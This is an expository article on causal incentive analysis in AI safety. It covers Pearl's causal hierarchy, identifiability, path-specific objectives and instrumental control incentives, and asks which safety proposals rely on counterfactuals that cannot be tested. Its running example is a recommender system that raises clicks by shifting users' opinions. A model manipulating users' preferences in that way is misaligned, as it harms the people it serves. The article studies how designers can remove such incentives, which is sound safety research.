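# Which AI safety incentive proposals depend on counterfactual quantities that cannot be identified

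## Association, intervention and counterfactual: the three levels of causal question

Causal incentive analysis is a branch of AI safety research that studies what an AI agent stands to gain from influencing different parts of its surroundings. It also studies how designers might change the agent's objective so that it no longer gains from dangerous kinds of influence. Its tools come from the mathematical theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed since the 1990s. Many proposals in the field depend on comparing what followed from an agent's action with what would have followed had it acted otherwise, which nobody observes. For some proposals, designers can use ordinary records or a well-run experiment to make the comparison. For others, no experiment is enough, and designers have to rely on assumptions that cannot be tested with data.

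A social platform might train a system to recommend posts that get clicks. The system can raise its score by finding posts that users already like, but also by nudging users towards tastes that are easier to predict. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such preferences a *delicate state*: a part of the world for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate influence easily damages. They want the system to gain nothing by changing users' preferences, so they score each action as though those preferences had developed as they would have under some default action, such as showing posts at random. This does not require the designer to decide which preferences users ought to have.

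More recent proposals still use this idea, and each requires the designer to know something about a history that did not happen. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) predicts the preference shifts a recommender would cause before it is deployed and penalises departures from a set of "safe shifts", but concedes that there is no ground truth for human preferences to check against. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) caps the total amount and speed of preference change, measured from the path that preferences would have taken under a baseline policy.

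### Structural causal models and potential responses

A *structural causal model* is a set of functions that determine each variable from its direct causes and a background noise term, with a probability distribution over the noise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) models the recommender with three variables: the posts $D$, which are political or apolitical; the user's opinion $O$, which depends on the posts; and the clicks $U$, which depend on the posts and the opinion. The noise covers factors the model leaves out, such as the user's upbringing or the morning's news. Once the noise is fixed, so is every other variable, so one setting of the noise represents one particular user on one particular day. All the probability in the model comes from not knowing which setting holds.

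An *intervention*, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use a pair of dice to distinguish intervention from observation. Let $X$ be the sum of the dice and $Y$ their difference. If we see that the sum is 2, we know that both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. If we instead write down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, we have intervened on $X$, and the chance that the difference is 0 remains one in six.

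The *potential response* $Y_x$ is the value $Y$ would take, with the noise held fixed, if an intervention set $X$ to $x$. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Write $L$ for that choice, $A$ for a student's attendance and $T$ for the student's test score. Suppose the student starts from 60 points, attending adds 20, and having a recording to revise from adds 10, but the student stays at home whenever there is a recording. Without a recording, the student attends and scores 80. The potential response $T_l$, the score with the lecture online, is 70.

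One potential response can also be used to define another. The *nested potential response* $T_{A_l}$ is the score if the lecture stays offline but attendance takes the value it would have had with the lecture online. For this student it is 60. Calculating it requires knowing how the student would attend with a recording and how the same student would score without one, which are facts about two incompatible settings. With this value, we can split the ten-point loss into 20 points lost through attendance and 10 gained from the recording itself.

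For the recommender, the matching quantity is $U_{O_d}$, the clicks that the ordinary posts would receive if the user held the opinion that some other post $d$ would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues need the reverse, with the posts the system chose and the preferences the user would have had under the default.

### Three kinds of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

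| Level | General question | Formula | The recommender's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How does seeing $X$ change my belief in $Y$? | $P(y \mid x)$ | What opinions do people who see political posts hold? |
| Intervention | What happens to $Y$ if I do $X$? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | What opinions would people hold if the platform showed everyone political posts? |
| Counterfactual | What would $Y$ have been under $x$, given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | This user saw political posts and holds a certain opinion. Would the user hold it after apolitical ones? |

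The answers to the three kinds of question can differ widely within a single population. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients usually show a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe a drug when they see it. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't, so by association the drug looks very effective. But if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, and if no one did, 40 per cent would. The drug helps resistant patients and hurts the others, and the doctors had been giving it mostly to resistant patients. The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. The answer is about 2 per cent, but this can be calculated only because the example's functions are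 known. A hospital could not determine it even with perfect records and a perfect trial.

Pearl explains that nobody can rerun an experiment on people who took a drug to see how the same people fare without it. The problem arises only when using answers at a lower level to answer questions at a higher one. Anyone who can answer every counterfactual question can also answer every interventional one, and therefore every observational one, because an observation is an intervention that sets nothing, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states formally.

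An agent that learns by trial and error works at the interventional level, since it acts and records what follows. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a driving example to distinguish this level from the counterfactual one. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is an interventional question, because the driver can still choose to brake. Once the driver has braked and avoided the accident, asking whether the hard braking was the reason is a counterfactual question, and braking hard on other occasions does not by itself answer it.

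### Identifiability, and two models that no experiment separates

A quantity is *identifiable* from some stated data and assumptions if every structural causal model that fits them gives the quantity the same value. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that fit the data and assumptions but give it different values. Collecting more data of the same kind cannot help, because the definition already assumes an unlimited amount. Pearl describes the practical counterpart as an engine that takes in assumptions, a query and data, and either returns a formula for the answer or reports that the query is non-identifiable.

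The simplest example of this failure uses two fair coins. The platform tosses the first to assign each user one of two feeds, $X = 0$ or $X = 1$. Let $Y$ be 1 if the user comes to hold a certain opinion and 0 if not. The noise $\varepsilon$ is the second coin toss, also 0 or 1, and is independent of the first. In model A, $Y = \varepsilon$, so the feed has no effect. In model B, $Y = \varepsilon \text{ XOR } X$, so $Y$ equals $\varepsilon$ under feed 0 and the opposite of $\varepsilon$ under feed 1.

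| Noise $\varepsilon$ | Model A: $Y_0$ | Model A: $Y_1$ | Model B: $Y_0$ | Model B: $Y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In observational data from either model, each of the four combinations of feed and opinion occurs a quarter of the time. If everyone is assigned to the same feed, half the users hold the opinion in both models, whichever feed is chosen. In model B, the users who hold it on feed 1 are the ones who would not hold it on feed 0, but counting opinions cannot reveal this. If everyone's opinion is set instead, the two feeds remain equally likely in both models. These are the only possible observations and experiments on the two variables, so no measurement of them can tell the models apart.

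The probability that a user's opinion depends on the feed, $P(Y_0 \neq Y_1)$, is 0 in model A and 1 in model B. In model A, a user who got feed 1 and does not hold the opinion has $\varepsilon = 0$ and would have lacked it under feed 0 as well. In model B, the same user has $\varepsilon = 1$ and would certainly have held the opinion under feed 0. Bareinboim and colleagues give an equivalent example of a patient who took a treatment and died, after a trial in which the treatment showed no effect on survival. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment was fatal.

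Real experiments on feeds have the same limitation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved political opinion in a conservative direction. Nature Asia gives the number of participants as 4,965 and reports that the effects outlasted the return to a chronological feed. This is good interventional evidence on whether recommenders change what people think, but it does not identify the users whose opinions the feed changed or count any it moved the other way. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. Models A and B both predict a null average like that one.

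An added assumption can make the counterfactual identifiable. Suppose that no user would hold the opinion under feed 0 but lack it under feed 1. Since half the users hold it under each feed, no user can change in the opposite direction either, which leaves only model A. But the feed experiment cannot confirm the assumption, because model B violates it and produces the same data.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

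The coin example is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *causal hierarchy theorem* for acyclic models whose variables take finitely many values. It states that data from a lower level almost never determine all the answers at a higher one. "Almost never" means that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that its lower-level data determine all its higher-level answers is zero.

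Observational data never determine the whole interventional level, because for any model one can build another with the same observations but different effects of some action. The step from experiments to counterfactuals takes more care, since most changes to a model's functions also change experimental results. The proof therefore takes two settings of the noise under which some potential response differs, and swaps the two values in a small share of cases. This leaves every experimental frequency unchanged but alters how the responses vary together across worlds.

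An exception is when $Y$ copies $X$ with no noise of its own, so experiments determine every counterfactual about the pair. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that language models are a less trivial exception because their distinctive structure gives counterfactual and observational distributions the same form, at least when one conditions only on the root variable, which has no causes inside the model.

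The theorem guarantees only that some higher-level question stays open when we have data but no assumptions about the mechanisms behind them. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating it as a general impossibility result, since much of causal inference consists in finding modest assumptions under which a particular higher-level quantity can be computed. So a safety proposal does not fail merely because its definition includes a counterfactual, and the particular quantity has to be checked. Farquhar and colleagues checked theirs and concluded that experiments cannot identify it except for effects within a single time step.

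### Decisions, utilities and incentives

A *causal influence diagram* adds an agent to a causal model by marking some nodes of the causal graph as the agent's decisions and others as its utilities; the rest are ordinary variables. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The ordinary variables are physical activity, which the system cannot measure, and the step count from a fitness tracker, which it can. An arrow into the decision represents information the agent has when it decides, which here is only the step count.

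A decision node has no structural function until someone supplies a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes, possibly with some randomness. Adding the policy to the other functions and the noise gives an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and potential responses mean the same as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected sum of utilities.

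An *incentive property* is a claim about what an agent that is optimal for its objective would gain by influencing or responding to a variable. Such claims do not depend on how the agent works inside. Carey and colleagues point out that one can predict, without reading a competent chess program's code, that it will try to capture the opponent's queen. For an incentive to control a variable, they count only the influence that the agent can exert through its own decision. They criticize an earlier definition, on which an agent has an incentive over any variable that it would profit from setting at will, because it implies that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though no move can bring this about. On their stricter test, the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, which responds to the decision and affects the scores, but none to control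 whether students fall ill. Their formal definition compares the agent's actual utility with a nested potential response, so it belongs to the counterfactual level.

In the recommender's diagram, arrows run from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks, so the agent can increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the reward. However, the model must predict the clicks of the original user, before earlier posts had any effect, and they suggest training it on posts that the platform offers one at a time. The redesign therefore still depends on what an uninfluenced user would have done.

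### Two views of what safety requires

On one view, the design of safe agents must depend on counterfactual quantities, because safety requires comparing what happens with what would otherwise have happened. Manipulating people means leaving them with preferences they would not otherwise have had, and harming them means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Pearl notes that civil courts reason in the same way when they ask whether the injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action. An agent that considers only the distribution of outcomes under each action treats models A and B alike, although in model B its choice of feed reverses every user's opinion.

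The rival view is that experiments can supply everything safety needs, because an agent only has to choose among actions and a trial can measure the results of each. The difference between models A and B will never appear in any recorded outcome, so it is fair to ask what a safety rule gains by depending on it, or how anyone would notice if the rule got it wrong. Such doubts are older than the AI safety literature. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about the counterfactual level, and reply that anyone who accepts a structural causal model of a domain has already accepted the counterfactuals it implies.

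Experiments can sometimes measure counterfactual quantities that the three-level picture suggests are out of reach. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, study quantities that become accessible through a special kind of randomisation, and observe that models with stronger assumptions are harder, and sometimes impossible, to falsify. In some systems, an experimenter can feed different versions of the same input to different mechanisms in a single unit, and so directly sample a quantity that appears to span two worlds. Such a quantity is called *realizable*. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, build a theory of action on this possibility, but they require the experimental capabilities to be stated each time, because "a mathematically defined counterfactual need not be experimentally available".

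## How to tell whether a counterfactual quantity can be learned

Some counterfactual questions can be answered with an ordinary trial and simple arithmetic. Suppose half of a platform's users choose feed 1 and half choose feed 0. Of those who choose feed 1, 60 per cent hold a certain opinion. A trial shows that if every user got feed 1, 50 per cent would hold it. That figure is an average over the two halves, so 40 per cent of the users who chose feed 0 would have held the opinion on feed 1, or $P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0) = 0.4$. With three feeds this arithmetic fails, because the trial average covers two groups whose rates are unknown. Even with two feeds, such data don't determine the share of users whose opinion depends on the feed, which was 0 in model A and 1 in model B.

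### When a mechanism needs two values of the same input

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl 2012, first presented in 2007) gives a general test for whether experiments determine a counterfactual probability. The test assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph, that the graph has no cycles, and that the results of every possible experiment on its variables are available. The graph shows which variables enter which functions, and which pairs of variables share noise because an unrecorded factor affects both. The functions can take any form.

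To apply the test, the analyst draws one copy of the graph for each world that the question mentions. All the copies share the same noise, since they describe the same person. The analyst merges any two copies of a variable that have the same noise and the same inputs, because they must be equal, and drops everything that has no influence on the answer. The remaining variables fall into groups, with two variables in one group if they share noise directly or through a chain of others. The probability is unidentifiable if and only if some group needs two different values of the same input. A value that the input actually took counts too, so a group that contains the user's real choice of feed 0 and a response to feed 1 is in conflict. (The two-feed calculation above is an exception, which works on any graph because the input has only two values.)

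In a trial, each mechanism runs once per person, with one value for each input. The trial can show how the members of a group vary together under feed 0 or under feed 1, but not how one member's response to feed 0 relates to another member's response to feed 1. This limit doesn't matter if the two responses share no noise, because they are then independent and the analyst can multiply their separate probabilities.

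Shpitser and Pearl prove the negative half with pairs of models much like A and B. In the simplest version, the feed $X$ may affect both whether a user shares a post, $Y$, and whether the user buys something, $Z$. A hidden coin flip $U$ also affects both. In the first model, $Y$ and $Z$ both equal $U \text{ XOR } X$. In the second, both equal $U$ regardless of the feed. In both models, half the users share whichever feed the platform assigns, and the users who share are exactly the ones who buy. Yet the probability that $Y_0$ equals $Z_1$ is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

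A counterfactual quantity can sometimes be learned even when it involves several worlds. In a three-world example, Shpitser and Pearl ask how likely a patient is to show a symptom under one dose of a drug, given that the patient in fact took another dose, took a second drug, and had a known intermediate reaction to that second drug. In their graph, the first drug affects the symptom only through an intermediate variable with its own separate noise, so no group contains a conflict and their algorithm returns a formula in terms of experimental results. They prove that whenever the algorithm fails, no other method can succeed under the same assumptions.

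Stronger assumptions can make more counterfactuals identifiable. In a linear model, every counterfactual is identifiable from experiments. If $Y = \beta X + \varepsilon$, the effect of changing $X$ is the same for everyone, so the analyst can calculate a person's counterfactual $Y$ by adding $\beta$ times the change in $X$ to their observed $Y$. Shpitser and Pearl use this to argue against Dawid's proposal to avoid counterfactuals altogether, because one can find out what would make a counterfactual testable only by writing it down.

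### Effects along chosen paths

A *path-specific effect* is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen causal paths while the other paths carry the effect of a default action. In the recommender, let $d$ be the posts the system chose and $d_0$ the default posts. To count only the direct path from posts to clicks, the designer needs the nested response $U_{d, O_{d_0}}$, which combines the chosen posts with the opinion from the default ones. If the opinion and the clicks share no noise, two ordinary experiments supply the answer:

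$$P(U_{d, O_{d_0}} = u) = \sum_o P(U_{d,o} = u)\, P(O_{d_0} = o).$$

One experiment measures opinions under the default posts, and the other sets posts and opinions together and measures clicks.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) settles the general case. It assumes a known acyclic graph, independent noise terms for all variables, and the results of every experiment. Under these assumptions, experiments identify a path-specific effect if and only if the graph has no *recanting witness*. A recanting witness is a variable $R$, other than the action, such that a chosen path runs from the action through $R$ to the outcome, and at least one path from $R$ to the outcome lies outside the chosen set.

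Suppose that posts affect how long a user stays on the platform, $R$, and that time on the platform affects both opinions and clicks. The designer wants to count clicks that come from longer visits but not clicks that come from changed opinions. The path from posts through time to clicks is chosen, and the path from posts through time and opinions to clicks is not. Time must then take its value under the chosen posts where it affects clicks, and its value under the default posts where it affects opinions. The probability becomes

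$$\sum_{r, r', o} P(U_{r,o} = u)\, P(O_{r'} = o)\, P(R_d = r, R_{d_0} = r').$$

Experiments supply the first two factors. The third is the joint probability of one variable's responses to two actions, which is the conflict in Shpitser and Pearl's test.

The error can take its largest possible value. Let $R$ be 1 for a long visit and 0 for a short one, let the opinion $O$ equal $R$, and let the user click exactly when $R$ and $O$ agree. If visit length does not depend on the posts, as opinion did not depend on the feed in model A, the two values of $R$ are equal and every user clicks. If the chosen posts reverse each user's visit length, as in model B, nobody clicks. Both versions give the same results in every experiment.

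If the graph had no arrow from time to clicks, there would be no witness, because every path through $R$ would run through opinions and carry the default. A fork at the action itself is also not a problem, because the designer knows both values of the action and can set them. In tasks with many steps, however, the delicate state can itself become the witness.

### The assumption of independent noise

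Even without a witness, the formula for the simple mediated effect assumes independent noise, and ordinary trials cannot fully test that assumption. The formula multiplies the probability of an opinion under the default posts by the probability of a click under the chosen posts. This requires $O_{d_0}$ and $U_{d,o}$ to be independent, although they belong to worlds with different posts.

An example with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows what can go wrong. A user's opinion is $a$ under the default posts and $b$ under the chosen ones. Nobody clicks on the default posts. A user clicks on the chosen posts when $b$ differs from $c$ in the separate-noise model, and when $b$ differs from $a$ in the shared-noise model.

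| Probability | Separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the opinion, default posts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Holds the opinion, chosen posts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Clicks, chosen posts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Clicks, chosen posts, opinion set to 0 or to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Clicks, chosen posts, opinion as under default posts | 1/2 | 0 |

Under the chosen posts, opinions and clicks are also statistically unrelated in both models, so a search for hidden common causes in the trial data finds nothing. The formula gives one half for both, which is right for the separate-noise model and badly wrong for the shared-noise model. Shared noise is plausible, because a user's temperament could shape both the opinion they would have formed on ordinary posts and their reaction to unusual ones.

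*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) compares two readings of the same causal graph. Under the stronger reading, all noise terms are independent, which implies that responses in different worlds are independent of each other. The weaker reading assumes independence only among responses that can occur together in one world. No randomised experiment on the graph's variables can distinguish the two readings, but the simple mediated effect is identifiable only under the stronger one. An analyst who draws the graph and applies the formula for that effect is therefore making an assumption that no such experiment could refute.

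Robins and Richardson accept mediated effects that an analyst can restate as the effect of a real intervention. Suppose that smoking raises the risk of a heart attack partly through blood pressure, that nicotine is the only part of a cigarette that affects blood pressure, and that nicotine has no other effect on the heart. The effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure is then the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes, which a trial could measure by treating nicotine and the rest of the cigarette as two separate treatments.

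### Sampling a counterfactual directly

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a general theory of experiments that separate a cause's inputs in this way. Its basic physical assumption is that each person, or other experimental unit, can pass through each causal mechanism at most once. Two mechanisms can still receive different versions of the same input.

They describe two ways to obtain data of this kind. An experimenter may be able to record the action that a unit was about to take and then assign another at random. This samples the intended action and the response together, so it reveals $P(Y_x \mid X = x')$ even when there are many possible actions. In one of their constructed examples, a social media user wants to stay within a daily limit. She succeeds 65 per cent of the time if she follows her inclination to use desktop or mobile, and 70 per cent if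 she always uses the better of the two. If she notes her inclination each evening and learns which device works best for each inclination, she succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

The other way is to change an input for only one of the mechanisms that receive it. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine auditors who suspect that an automated speeding-ticket system penalises red cars. Colour might affect tickets directly, through bias in the system, or indirectly, because pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car in ways that change its speed. The auditors need the probability of a ticket if the system saw a red car but the driver drove as they would in a blue one. Road obstacles affect both the driving and the video, so speed and tickets share noise, and ordinary trials cannot identify this probability. But the auditors can film blue cars and recolour them red in the footage, so that the system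 receives footage of a red car while the driving is still that of a blue one. This lets them sample the counterfactual without assuming independent noise.

This method works only if the colour reaches the ticketing system solely through the pixels that the auditors edit, and the edit changes nothing else. A platform could do something similar by letting users form opinions under default posts and then recording their clicks on the chosen posts, provided that seeing the chosen posts didn't change their opinions before they clicked. In the coin example, that experiment would reveal the shared noise immediately, because nobody would click.

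Because such experiments are possible, Robins and Richardson's objection applies less widely. Yang and Bareinboim show that the independence assumption behind the simple mediated effect can be tested in principle, if an experimenter can give each mechanism its own value of the input. They recommend assuming only that independence, because the full independent-noise model also includes claims about how one variable responds to two inputs at once, which even these experiments cannot falsify. But an experimenter who can run the test can also sample the mediated effect itself, and so hardly needs the assumption. Most designers who rely on the formula cannot separate the inputs, so the objection still applies to them.

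Some quantities cannot be learned by experiment even when the experimenter can give every mechanism a separate value of every input. Raghavan and Bareinboim's criterion uses a list of each potential response in the question and all the potential responses that feed into it. An experimenter with these powers can realize the joint distribution if and only if no variable appears in the list under two different settings. In the ticket example, speed appears only as it would be in a blue car and the ticket only as the system would issue it for a red one, so the distribution is realizable. In the example with the recanting witness, visit length appears under both the chosen and the default posts, so the distribution is not realizable. The joint distribution of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ is not realizable in any graph where $X$ affects $Y$.

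The criterion can also show that a quantity can be learned even though it fails Shpitser and Pearl's test. Suppose a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for financial aid, and the two models may share biases from past decisions. The college wants to know whether applicants who pass for admission but are refused aid would also be refused aid if they were of another race. The answer depends on the joint distribution of the admission decision for one race and the aid decision for another, and the two decisions share noise. If race is visible only through the applicant's name, the college can sample this distribution directly by sending the same application to the two models under different names. In Raghavan and Bareinboim's 1,000 simulations, nearly half the systems trained with ordinary interventional fairness measures had a true disparity above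 the 5 per cent limit, while systems trained on the directly sampled measure nearly always met it.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that if a quantity lies beyond what maximal experiments could sample, no causal graph makes it identifiable from observational, interventional and realizable counterfactual data combined. The result doesn't rule out identification under assumptions about the functions, such as linearity. Data may also confine the quantity to an interval, though Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, give an example in which running both available trials may still leave an interval 0.4 wide.

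### Losses that compare several outcomes

A designer who only needs to choose between policies may not need the joint distribution of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study when data can be used to rank policies whose loss depends on what each available action would have led to. They assume *strong ignorability*, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the action taken is independent of the potential outcomes and every action has some chance of occurring. A properly randomised trial satisfies this. They also assume a bounded loss and finitely many actions and outcomes.

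For a person whose outcomes under the $K$ actions would be $y_0, \dots, y_{K-1}$, a loss is *additive* if it has the form

$$\ell(d; y_0, \dots, y_{K-1}) = h(y_0, \dots, y_{K-1}) + \sum_{k} w_k(d, y_k).$$

Each term $w_k$ may depend on the chosen action $d$ and only one of the outcomes. The term $h$ may combine the outcomes in any way but cannot depend on the action. All the terms may also depend on recorded characteristics. Koch and Imai prove that the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies is identifiable if and only if the loss is additive. The expected loss itself is identifiable for every policy if and only if the loss has an additive form with no $h$.

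Additivity is sufficient because the expected value of $w_k(d, Y_k)$ depends only on the distribution of outcomes under action $k$, which a trial measures. The term $h$ is unknown but has the same expected value under every policy, so it cancels when policies are compared.

The case of two actions and two outcomes shows why additivity is also necessary. Let $\Delta(y_0, y_1)$ be the loss from action 1 minus the loss from action 0. Take a small share of the population from the types $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, half from each, and reassign it equally to $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The outcome rates under each action stay the same, so no trial detects the change. The expected difference in loss stays the same only if

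$$\Delta(0,0) + \Delta(1,1) = \Delta(0,1) + \Delta(1,0),$$

which holds exactly when $\Delta$ is a sum of one term in $y_0$ and one in $y_1$. Moving the whole population in this way turns model B into model A.

In Koch and Imai's medical example, killing a patient with a treatment is worse than failing to save one by withholding it. Suppose causing a death counts as a loss of 2, failing to prevent one counts as a loss of 1, and treatment has a side benefit worth 0.25. A trial finds that half the patients survive with or without treatment. If treatment affects nobody's survival, as in model A, the doctor should treat and collect the side benefit. If treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half, as in model B, the average loss is 0.75 from treating, after subtracting the side benefit, and 0.5 from withholding, so the doctor should withhold. The doctor cannot learn from the trial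 which model is correct. If the two kinds of death count equally, the loss is additive and the doctor should treat in both cases.

Koch and Imai prove that when there are only two actions, every additive counterfactual loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss, which depends only on the action taken and the outcome that followed. This is because the only comparison is between action 1 and action 0, and each of its two terms can serve as the ordinary loss for one action. The equivalence holds for ranking by expected loss in a given population. A designer who minimises the worst expected loss across possible populations may still choose different policies under the two losses, because the ordinary loss omits a term that can vary between populations.

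With three or more actions, an additive loss can rank policies in a way that no ordinary loss can reproduce in general. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release an arrestee, release the arrestee under supervision, or detain the arrestee until trial. The judge wants to avoid crime but also regrets detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. The regret depends on one unobserved outcome at a time, so the loss is additive and a randomized trial can rank the judge's policies. Suppose two populations differ only in how well people behave under supervision. An ordinary loss must compare detention with release in the same way in both, since neither option involves supervision. The judge's loss makes detention worse in the population where supervision works better.

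If the judge also adds a penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, the loss depends jointly on two outcomes and is no longer additive. It becomes additive again if no one would commit a crime only under supervision. More generally, every counterfactual loss is additive when outcomes are binary and the actions can be put in a single order in which no one's outcome ever gets worse. A trial can refute that ordering but cannot establish it. Koch and Imai also express additivity as a system of linear equations, so designers can check a proposed loss before they collect any data.

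### A procedure for checking a proposal

The results combine into a check for any safety objective that refers to what would have happened otherwise.

1. Write the objective in potential responses, and remove any nesting. For instance, $P(U_{d, O_{d_0}} = u)$ becomes $\sum_o P(U_{d,o} = u, O_{d_0} = o)$. This shows which responses the objective needs jointly and which it needs only one at a time.
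2. If the objective ranks actions by their outcomes, subtract the loss for one action from the loss for another. If every such difference is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome under one action, a randomised trial can rank the policies, and the check ends here.
3. Otherwise, trace each joint probability back through the causal graph and list every variable with the setting that it requires. If a variable appears under two settings, as a recanting witness does, experiments and the graph generally cannot fix the quantity. The designer has to add an assumption about the functions, such as linearity or a fixed direction of effect, or change the objective.
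4. If no variable appears twice, find out whether an experimenter can record intended actions or supply different mechanisms with different inputs in the way that the quantity requires. If so, sample it directly.
5. If not, look for shared noise among the responses that need different values of the same input. Where the graph shows none, calculate the quantity from ordinary experiments, and list the independence between worlds among the proposal's untested assumptions. Where the graph shows shared noise, apply Shpitser and Pearl's test to the whole graph.

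## Incentives to control: a property defined by comparing worlds

Many safety proposals aim to stop an agent from using some part of the world as a means to its ends, so it matters whether experiments can detect an incentive to do so. An agent can value a variable it cannot affect. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides each day whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler does not change it. He cares how green the grass is, and his watering affects that, so the greenness can be something he acts to control.

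A definition of what an agent would use as a means therefore has to combine motive with ability. Experiments can test whether the decision changes $X$ and whether changing $X$ changes the agent's utility, but a yes to both doesn't show that the agent can gain by influencing $X$. Suppose that putting a lecture online changes only whether a student arrives early or on time, and that only missing the lecture costs marks. The decision affects the student's arrival, and arrival affects the marks, yet the lecturer gains nothing by changing when the student arrives. So we have to compare two worlds and ask whether utility would change if $X$ took the value that a different decision would have given it, with everything else left as it was.

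### Four properties and their levels

Decision analysts had already developed ways to measure what an agent would like to know and control. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a game in which a player wins 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Without seeing the coin, the player expects to win 0.5. Seeing it first raises this to 1, so the coin's *value of information* is 0.5. Being allowed to place the coin heads up would also raise it to 1, so its *value of control* is also 0.5, even though the player's guess cannot affect the coin. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) counts a positive value of either kind as an incentive.

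Two further properties describe what an optimal agent's decision depends on and which variables it affects utility through. In the table, $U$ is the agent's total utility, $D$ is its decision, $\pi$ is a policy, $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, $pa$ is the information the agent has when it decides, and $g$ is a new rule for setting $X$.

| Property of $X$ | Condition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value of information | $\max_{\pi \text{ sees } X} E_\pi[U] > \max_{\pi \text{ does not}} E_\pi[U]$ | Intervention |
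| Positive value of control | $\max_{\pi, g} E_\pi[U_{g}] > \max_\pi E_\pi[U]$ | Intervention |
| Response incentive | For every $\pi^*$, some $x$ and noise setting $\varepsilon$ give $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ | Counterfactual |
| Instrumental control incentive | For every $\pi^*$, some $pa$ and $d$ give $E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa]$ | Counterfactual |

Value of information and value of control each compare two averages, and a trial could measure each average separately. In the coin game, records of past tosses would be enough to calculate the averages, because the guess affects only the score and the scoring rule is known.

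A *response incentive* on $X$ exists if, under every optimal policy, some change to $X$ would have changed the decision in the same circumstances. Mr Jones responds to the weather forecast and, through it, to the weather, but he has no reason to respond to whether the newspaper arrived. Designers want a response incentive on an instruction to shut down, but usually not on a person's race or gender. A policy is *counterfactually unfair* with respect to such an attribute if the decision about a person could have been different had the attribute been different. Carey proves that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

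Experiments cannot always detect a response incentive. Suppose an operator sets a switch to 0 or 1, a light shows 0 or 1, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for matching the light. The only optimal policy is to copy the light. If the light shows the result of a fair coin toss, the switch never affects the decision. If the light shows the coin XOR the switch, flipping the switch would always have reversed the decision. As with models A and B, no experiment on the switch, the light and the decision can distinguish the two cases.

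### The control condition, term by term

Carey and colleagues defined the instrumental control incentive. In their lecture example, the lecturer does best by keeping the lecture offline, and the student scores 80. That score is the right-hand side of the condition, $E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa]$, which is the utility the agent expects from following its optimal policy, given what it has observed.

The left-hand side starts from the potential response $X_d$. If $X$ is attendance and $d$ is putting the lecture online, $X_d$ is staying at home. The nested response $U_{X_d}$ is the value of $U$ when $X$ is set to $X_d$ and everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. This is the 60 points calculated earlier. Since 60 differs from 80, there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

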